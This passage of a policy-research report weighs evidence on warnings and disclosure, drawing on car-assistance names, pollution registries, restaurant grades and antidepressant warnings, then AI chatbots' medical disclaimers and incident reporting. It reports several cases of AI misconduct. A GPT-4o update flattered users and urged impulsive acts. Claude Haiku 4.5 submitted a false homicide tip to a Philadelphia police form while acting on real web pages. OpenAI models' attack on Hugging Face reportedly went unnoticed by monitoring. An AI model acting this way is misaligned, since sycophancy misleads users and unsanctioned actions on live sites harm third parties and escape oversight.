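*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. With about 800 answers per name, chance is very unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. The researchers assigned the names at random and varied nothing else, so the result is direct evidence that a name can cause a misunderstanding. The tobacco and Exxon cases offer no comparably direct evidence.

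The effect of a driver-assistance system's name depended on the question. According to the slides for IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022), 37% of survey respondents thought it was safe to keep a foot away from the pedals with "Autopilot", but just as many thought so with Cadillac's "Super Cruise". Only 25% thought so with "Traffic Jam Assist", a name that describes a limited task.

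The main objection is that Tesla buyers learn more about Autopilot than its name. The manual tells them to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car warns them if they don't. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said of the manual's instruction that the message "clearly hasn't reached everybody". A second objection is that the survey measured beliefs rather than driving. IIHS mentioned three fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on, but these crashes can't show that the drivers would have behaved differently if the system had a different name.

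A second IIHS study tested whether better information inside the car would help. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes and said what its automated systems were doing. Half of them first received a short explanation of the dashboard symbols. The explanation helped many of them notice when the car had stopped steering itself, but they often couldn't say why it had stopped. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when the car had not detected a vehicle far ahead.

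AI labs choose names and descriptions too. Nick Turley has described ChatGPT as a "second opinion", which might suggest a qualified professional to some users and a casual check to others. A lab could test this cheaply by copying the IIHS survey, giving people different descriptions of the same chatbot and asking what they would trust it to do.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Compulsory disclosure has a longer record in pollution than in AI. In 1986 Congress passed a law that makes American factories with at least ten employees report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, if they handle more than a set amount of it. The government publishes the figures in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress hoped that publicity would persuade factories to release less, which the law doesn't require.

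The figures were news to journalists and investors. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied their first release, in June 1989. The more pollution a company reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day of the release, after allowing for normal market movements.

Factories' reported toxic releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the Environmental Protection Agency presented the inventory as one of the country's most cost-effective environmental tools. But nobody had tracked toxic releases before 1987, so researchers can't tell whether they were already falling.

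Oil refineries reported some of the largest reductions in toxic releases, and Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, looked for explanations other than disclosure. Refineries had become much cleaner relative to their output. Their toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, such as soot and sulphur, and strict local rules on that pollution also affected toxic releases. Equipment that refineries had installed to comply with ordinary pollution rules was apparently removing toxic chemicals as well. Bui concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the reductions, but that its supporters had overstated its effect.

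Bui also questioned the evidence from share prices. The government published every company's figures on the same day, so an unrelated event that day, such as a drop in oil prices, could have lowered all the refiners' shares together. A researcher who treated each company as an independent test would then count one coincidence as dozens of confirmations. After Bui corrected for this, the effect on oil companies' shares was no longer statistically significant. This weakens Hamilton's finding but doesn't overturn it, because the result covers only one industry.

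Evidence is also mixed on whether people living near factories responded. Bui and Christopher Mayer found that reported releases had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts, but the economist Nicholas Sanders found that additional data in the inventory led households to change their beliefs about local pollution.

Factories supplied the figures themselves, and the government checked very few of them. Bui describes data full of errors, including totals from some companies that were smaller than the sum of their parts. A factory could therefore improve its record by changing how it estimated its releases. AI labs' own test results have a similar weakness when nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

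State governments may have made the most difference. Refineries released much less toxic material per unit of output in states with specific goals for reducing releases. Bui thought the inventory had most likely led companies to clean up by giving state and local governments information that they used to regulate more strictly. If so, disclosure was most useful for supporting regulation rather than replacing it.

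### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant hygiene grades became the standard example of successful disclosure. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county voted to give restaurants grade cards based on their inspections, and the first cards appeared in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results posted in the window.

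In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that the number of people who went to hospital with food-related illnesses fell by about 20%. They also reported that restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had previously made no difference to revenue.

The fall in hospital admissions mattered most, because scores can rise without kitchens getting cleaner. Inspectors might have become more generous once a low grade could cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie relied on the hospital data to argue that kitchens had improved. They compared admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, before and after the change, and used admissions for other digestive illnesses as a second comparison.

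Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found a different explanation in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). A huge salmonella outbreak, which researchers traced mainly to one egg ranch, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s. Illness then fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants. The table shows Ho and colleagues' figures for Los Angeles and neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

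| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, repeating Jin and Leslie's analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. These imaginary grades appeared to reduce food-related admissions by about 24%, close to the 27% estimated for the real grades in Los Angeles. When the researchers compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the effect disappeared.

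Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal and confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen significantly compared with central and northern California, but not with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the new grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too, for example if restaurant chains raised their standards everywhere. This is possible, but it can't explain why illness began to fall several years before the grades existed.

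The grades may still have prevented some illness, but there is no longer good evidence that they did. Ho and colleagues estimated a reduction of about 10% in one of their corrected comparisons with the rest of California, with a 95% interval from a 23% reduction to a 6% increase. That interval includes the 20% reduction originally reported. Hospital admissions for food poisoning are rare and come in bursts, so a moderate benefit is hard to detect from them.

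By then the original result had influenced governments around the world. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after Jin and Leslie published it, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Legislators could make the same mistake with AI if they copy a disclosure rule because of one encouraging study.

Ho and colleagues did not dispute that diners responded to the grades, and a later study, *Digitizing Disclosure*, supports this. It used an experiment-like comparison to study what happened when the review site Yelp began showing hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. When the researchers added an alert only for restaurants with poor scores, intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received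 an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The scores were already public before the alert, so the further fall came from presenting them more prominently.

### Warnings that may have done harm

Warnings about antidepressants raise a different worry, that people may respond by giving up a treatment that was helping them. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began warning that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It later required a "black box" warning, its most prominent kind, on the label, and in 2007 extended this to young adults. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* reports that the warnings followed clinical trials in which suicidal thinking and behaviour were about twice as common among young people on antidepressants as on a placebo, although no participants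 died by suicide.

In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used records from 11 American health plans to compare actual figures after the warnings with projections based on earlier trends. Psychiatry Online reported the differences in the second year after the warnings, for a study population of 7.5 million people aged 10 to 64.

| Group | Antidepressant use | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs | Deaths by suicide |
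|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | −31% | +21.7% | no change |
| Young adults | −24.3% | +33.7% | no change |
| Older adults | −14.5% | no significant change | no change |

Lu and colleagues used the poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts, and concluded that attempts had risen among young people as antidepressant use fell. Because poisonings were very rare, the percentages make the two changes look more similar in size than they were. About 1,220 fewer young adults in every 100,000 were taking antidepressants, and about four more had a poisoning, based on absolute figures in The Mental Elf, a website that summarises health research.

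Critics objected to how Lu and colleagues measured suicide attempts. Hospitals recorded the cause of injuries too inconsistently for the researchers to count attempts directly, so they counted poisonings with psychiatric drugs, a measure that includes accidents and misses attempts by other methods. The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope* (2014) describes seven critical letters. In one, Catherine Barber, Deborah Azrael and Matthew Miller wrote that the evidence showed no increase in attempts or deaths among young people. According to a version of the letter on the blog 1boringoldman (2014), Barber and Miller had helped write the paper that Lu and colleagues cited to justify the measure.

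Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014) conceded that poisonings with psychiatric drugs were an imperfect measure of suicide attempts. In three health systems with better records, 62% to 80% of adolescents' poisonings with these drugs were deliberate overdoses, and such poisonings made up roughly 30% to 60% of suicide attempts across all age groups. They argued that missing many attempts would make a change harder to detect but would not create a false one. This holds only if the share of attempts missed stayed about the same. If accidental overdoses became more common in those years, the measure would also rise without any increase in attempts.

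Later reviews have not settled the dispute. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, found 34 studies and judged 11 rigorous enough to use. Several of these showed that young people received less mental health care after the warnings, and poisonings and suicide deaths then rose. The FDA had wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely, but the only study that measured this found no sign that they did. Stephen Soumerai and Christine Lu worked on both the 2014 study and this review, so the review is not an independent check.

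Reviewers on the other side interpret the fall in prescribing as a sign that the warning worked. *Duty to Warn* (2020) argues that doctors had become more careful, and cites evidence that young people newly diagnosed with depression became more likely to receive psychotherapy. Lu, Simon and Soumerai had said that young people did not receive more of the alternative treatments. This disagreement is central because stopping a drug is much less dangerous for a patient who gets another treatment than for one who gets nothing.

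The effect on prescribing may also have been temporary. *Duty to Warn* reports that antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that use of one common type of antidepressant in Britain and the Netherlands dipped during periods of heavy coverage but still doubled over the decade. A brief drop in treatment would be a weak explanation for suicides many years later.

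People still disagree about the warning's effect on youth suicide. In *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020) accused the warning's opponents of citing population trends misleadingly. An article in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation (2026) argued that the warning appears to have increased youth suicide. The warning was still in force in April 2026, according to Ignite Healthwise (2026), a publisher of patient information.

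The fall in prescribing after the warnings is much more widely accepted than the claim that this fall caused suicide attempts. The warnings came from a regulator, and patients usually needed a doctor's help to act on them, so the case is an imperfect guide to what a notice from an AI lab would do. But it suggests measuring what people do instead of the thing they were warned about. Someone who reads that a chatbot gives poor medical advice might see a doctor, or might get no advice at all. A lab that only counted how many people stopped asking medical questions would record both as successes.

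### When disclosure works

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the public-policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe successful disclosure as a cycle in which a company discloses information, people notice and understand it, they change what they buy or do, and the company notices the change and improves. The cycle is most likely to work when the information fits into decisions people already make and when companies already track how customers respond. Fung, Graham and Weil also recommend accurate, comparable figures, penalties for false reporting, and organised groups that can use the information on the public's behalf.

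Their model example was the Los Angeles restaurant grades, and Ho and colleagues point out that this example rested entirely on the Los Angeles evidence. Without the hospital result, the claim that completing the cycle makes people safer is weaker. The earlier steps in the cycle still have support, since diners did respond to the grades.

For everyday risks such as wrong medical advice, the conditions that depend on users and technology are fairly favourable to disclosure. Labs have information that users lack and would value. A chat window is a better place for a warning than a restaurant window, because the lab can show the warning when someone asks a risky question. Many users can switch to another chatbot in a minute or check the answer elsewhere, although an employee may have to use whichever product the employer bought. Labs also watch how people use their products and can change a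 model much faster than a restaurant can rebuild a kitchen.

The main thing AI companies' disclosures lack is a common, trustworthy measure. Los Angeles inspectors scored every restaurant on the same scale, but no public authority scores chatbots on how often they give dangerous advice. If each lab picked its own questions, a chatbot with a 2% error rate could be more dangerous than one with a 4% rate. Labs might also train their models to do well on a published test without making them safer in ordinary use, much as inspectors might have raised restaurants' grades even if the kitchens hadn't changed. Independent testers could reduce both problems by using the same questions for every lab and regularly replacing them.

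The information also has to reach people in a form they can use, and at present it mostly doesn't. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is true, but it gives people no reason to choose one chatbot over another, just as a card in every restaurant window saying that food can make people ill would not help diners choose a restaurant.

Catastrophic risk fits the cycle badly, because choosing a careful lab doesn't protect a customer from a disaster that another lab causes. Petrol buyers are in a similar position, since a refinery's toxic releases harm its neighbours but don't affect how well the petrol works. There is also no agreed way to measure the probability that a lab will cause a catastrophe, so customers could not compare labs on this risk even if they wanted to.

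Bui's explanation for the cleaner refineries suggests that disclosure can also work when governments, rather than customers, act on the information. State AI laws that require incident reports to public agencies could work this way. An agency would need enough technical staff to understand the reports, a way to check them, and the power to require changes.

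## What has under-communication cost users of AI?

No published study seems to have traced a user's injury to an AI company's silence about a risk. That would require showing that the company knew of the risk but said too little about it, that users therefore misjudged the risk and relied too much on the system, and that this reliance harmed them. Researchers have studied parts of this chain, but with different products and different people.

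### What the companies knew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it too eager to please. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

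Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. It had no specific test for excessive agreement, so this was a failure of testing more than of disclosure. But OpenAI also hadn't announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, so people whose chatbot suddenly began praising all their plans had no notice that anything had changed. Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin" but praised the second, longer one. Neither explanation included a count of people harmed, so the extent of the harm over those few days is unknown.

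The evidence is clearer that OpenAI knew about weaknesses in its safeguards for people in crisis. In August 2025 it wrote in a blog post that these safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It also said that it had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because its screening software rated the content as less serious than it was. OpenAI published the post on the day that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. It didn't say when it had first learned of the problem, so the post doesn't show how long it had kept quiet. In a 2026 update, OpenAI still described recognising risks that emerge over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

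Two months after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI published figures on users in distress. About 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (The Star, 2025). Based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, Dataconomy (2025) calculated that the first figure represents more than a million people a week. The second represents about 560,000.

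These numbers show how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not how many it harms. Many of them were presumably suicidal before they opened the app, and some may have found the conversation helpful. To estimate harm, we would also need to know what share of the answers were bad and what effect those answers had. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, an update raised the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules from 77% to 91% in tests about suicide, and from 27% to 92% in tests about psychosis.

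OpenAI deliberately built its mental-health tests around cases its models handled badly, and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. The 23% of suicide-related answers that had broken the rules therefore cannot be multiplied by 1.2 million users to estimate how many people received a bad answer each week.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI disclosed the problem and its fix together, reporting that it had reduced unwanted responses by 65% to 80%. People who had used the earlier model learned how poorly it handled prompts about psychosis only after OpenAI had replaced it.

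### What chatbots tell people about medical advice

Medical disclaimers are the best-documented case of AI companies' products giving users less information over time. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked 17 models 500 medical questions based on real web searches, three times each. They counted the answers that included an explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. They ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the years in the table are the models' release years.

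| Year of release | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

The decline was less steady than the averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, and most of the 2024 figure comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other eight models from 2024 average about 1.3%, close to the 2025 level. The study also reports that disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the 1.05% figure doesn't fit its own results, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type.

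Answers about drugs rarely included a disclaimer, even at the start. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of its answers on medication safety and drug interactions. None of the 2025 models included any in their answers on medication.

Sharma and colleagues, however, used a narrow definition of disclaimers that excluded advice to see a doctor, because such advice doesn't describe the model's own limitations. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and their results were much more reassuring. They gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. The models recommended this more strongly in more urgent cases.

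Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the first study, but 89% of its answers in the second included advice to see a professional. The questions also differed, and people describing unexplained symptoms more obviously need a doctor than people looking up a drug. Reis and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o to classify the answers, including its own, though its ratings agreed moderately to substantially with those of two doctors.

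Later studies found many more disclaimers than Sharma and colleagues did, but in no consistent pattern. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of questions about low back pain, found them in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet included them in all of its answers to written questions and none of its answers about images, although each model answered only five image questions. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found rates of 0% to 12% for versions of the same model interpreting mammograms. Both studies counted a disclaimer only if it mentioned the model's limits, so the definition doesn't explain the gap, but the wording of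 the questions might.

Statements that a model isn't qualified had therefore become rare in several companies' models by early 2025, though chatbots still urged caution. "See a doctor if this gets worse" warns a patient about the illness, but the patient may still assume that the rest of the answer is correct.

Even frequent disclaimers may not help users tell good answers from bad. Across ten fictional eye emergencies, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers that carried a disclaimer had almost no relationship to the share that were potentially harmful, according to *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*.

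### Do notices change what people do?

Leaving out notices harms users only if the notices would have changed their behaviour. An early experiment suggests that some wordings do change it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some of them, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". These participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than those who saw no such phrases.

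The researchers chose at random which answers would sound unsure, so the phrase did not indicate which ones were wrong. It presumably helped by making people more careful. An impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The notice beneath a chat window is also impersonal, and it never changes.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a standing notice that encouraged people to verify AI advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and answered again. One group saw the notice with the advice. Another saw highlighting on the words where the model's output was most uncertain, and a third saw advice that left out the final answer.

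All three reduced over-reliance to some extent, but they mostly also made people less willing to take good advice. Only the notice improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Any estimate of the harm from not warning users needs to account for the good advice they would reject if warned. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a notice makes people ten percentage points less likely to follow any answer. For every 1,000 answers, ten fewer people would follow a wrong one and 90 fewer would follow a right one. The notice would do more good than harm only if following a wrong answer were more than nine times as bad as missing a right one. That could easily be true for drug doses, but probably not for recipes.

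Users may also stop noticing a warning they see every day. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes this point and cites OpenAI, which had acknowledged it in 2023. If OpenAI knew this, it had reason to doubt that a permanent notice would be enough.

There is little direct evidence that people ignore chatbot disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and the disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much people said it had influenced them. Some trusted the AI more because they took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. But participants who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.25 average for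 everyone, so the question can't have measured influence very well. The study also lasted only one session, too short to show whether people grow used to a warning.

Telling users to check answers doesn't guarantee they will check them properly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some checked an answer by asking the same chatbot that had given it. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it had a warm manner.

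Encountering errors doesn't reliably make people more careful. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering a chatbot's hallucinations had not changed how much they trusted it, while 31% described a significant loss of trust. Some of those whose trust didn't change may have expected errors from the start.

These experiments support the claim that better-worded notices can reduce over-reliance while an experiment lasts. None of them tracked whether people went on to take a wrong dose outside the experiment.

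### What the lawsuits allege

Most public claims that a chatbot contributed to a death or serious injury come from lawsuits, and courts have usually not tested their allegations. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* described the case as part of "mounting litigation". On October 16 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

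Two other cases come closer to showing that bad advice led to injury. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice made him put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If that is accurate, her questions were in the category where Sharma and colleagues found the fewest disclaimers. But nobody has established what the chatbot told her about its limits, or whether she would have heeded a warning.

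Many of the suits mainly concern how OpenAI built the product. One mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026)). A man with bipolar disorder blames a lack of safeguards for deepening his delusions (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A jury could agree with both plaintiffs without deciding that a warning would have made a difference.

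The Raines also brought a failure-to-warn claim, which is harder to prove in this respect than their claims about design. The plaintiff generally has to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger, that its warnings were inadequate, and that a better warning would have prevented the harm. A teenager in despair may not act on a warning, but a parent who had read that the safeguards weaken in long conversations might have acted, so the parent would be the person to warn.

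OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit, filed in November 2025, relied partly on warnings it had already given. The company denied causing Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and told users not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. The first argument is serious because, if the count is right, the chatbot did repeatedly direct Adam to seek help. The terms are weaker evidence of what users understand, since few people read them.

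No court seems to have found that an AI company harmed a user by failing to warn. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google over her son's death may have come closest. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, which left open whether a warning would have saved him. The suits filed in October 2026 were less than two months old by early December.

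### The false tip in Philadelphia

Silence can also affect people who never chose to use an AI product. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled out the form, indicating it might have information about one of the killings (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

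On October 7, Anthropic told the police that the tip was false, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and it published its report two days later. The police had gone 81 days without knowing that the tip was false. In that time, Anthropic published two other reports on incidents involving its models, on July 30 and September 9.

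Detection apparently accounted for most of the delay. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic did not discover the tip until more than two months after Claude sent it. OpenAI's monitoring had similarly missed its models' attack on Hugging Face. But a company decides how closely to monitor a model that it lets act on real websites. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times.

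The delay did very little harm in this case. Police found the tip in the website's records, already marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic said that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact", and the police account supports that for this one. But the harm was limited by a spam filter, not by anything Anthropic did. If the tip had reached a detective, a warning in July could have prevented wasted work, while one in October would have come too late.

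### Separating silence from a faulty product

A count of injuries or lawsuits combines the effects of two failures, the product giving a wrong answer and the user not knowing to check it. An invented example shows how to separate them. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million medical questions, 5% of the answers are seriously wrong, 40% of the people who get a wrong answer act on it without checking, and 1% of those are injured. That makes 200 injuries. The table shows what would happen if a specific notice reduced the share who don't check to 30%, or if the company halved the error rate.

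| | Usual notice | Specific notice |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 200 injuries | 150 injuries |
| Model with half the errors | 100 injuries | 75 injuries |

With the current model, a better notice would have prevented 50 of the 200 injuries, so those 50 can be attributed to under-communication. A lab could measure this effect by randomly giving users of the same model either the usual notice or a specific one. If it were also introducing an improved model gradually, it could randomly choose who got it first and measure injuries under all four combinations of model and notice.

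Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, used a small version of this design with voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They had participants ask questions that had already produced potentially harmful answers, randomly added a message telling them to talk to a physician before acting, and asked what they would do next. Randomizing the message let the researchers isolate its effect, but participants were acting out medical problems they didn't have.

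The historical decline in disclaimers is a poor substitute for such an experiment. Models became more accurate over the same years, and Sharma and colleagues found that the models that interpreted images most accurately tended to include the fewest disclaimers. Comparing the health of people who used older and newer models would therefore mix the effect of fewer warnings with the effect of fewer errors.

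The main practical difficulty is that serious injuries are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 200 and 150 injuries per million, a lab would need about 1.1 million questions in each group, each from a different person. Academic researchers could not easily recruit that many people, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users a week. The lab would also have to find out what happened after the conversation, for example through follow-up surveys or the medical records of users who agreed to share them. Given the dispute over antidepressant warnings, it should count people who got no advice as well as those who got bad advice.

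The comparison group would see the same notice that everyone sees now, which weakens the objection that it is unethical to withhold a warning from half the users. The lab should stop the trial once it is clear that the specific notice prevents injuries. For suicidal users, a bad answer could be fatal within hours, so it would be safer to give everyone the best available safeguards and compare users before and after each improvement, though the evidence would be weaker.

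OpenAI already tests updates on a small share of users before a full release, as it did with the over-agreeable GPT-4o, so it could run such a trial.
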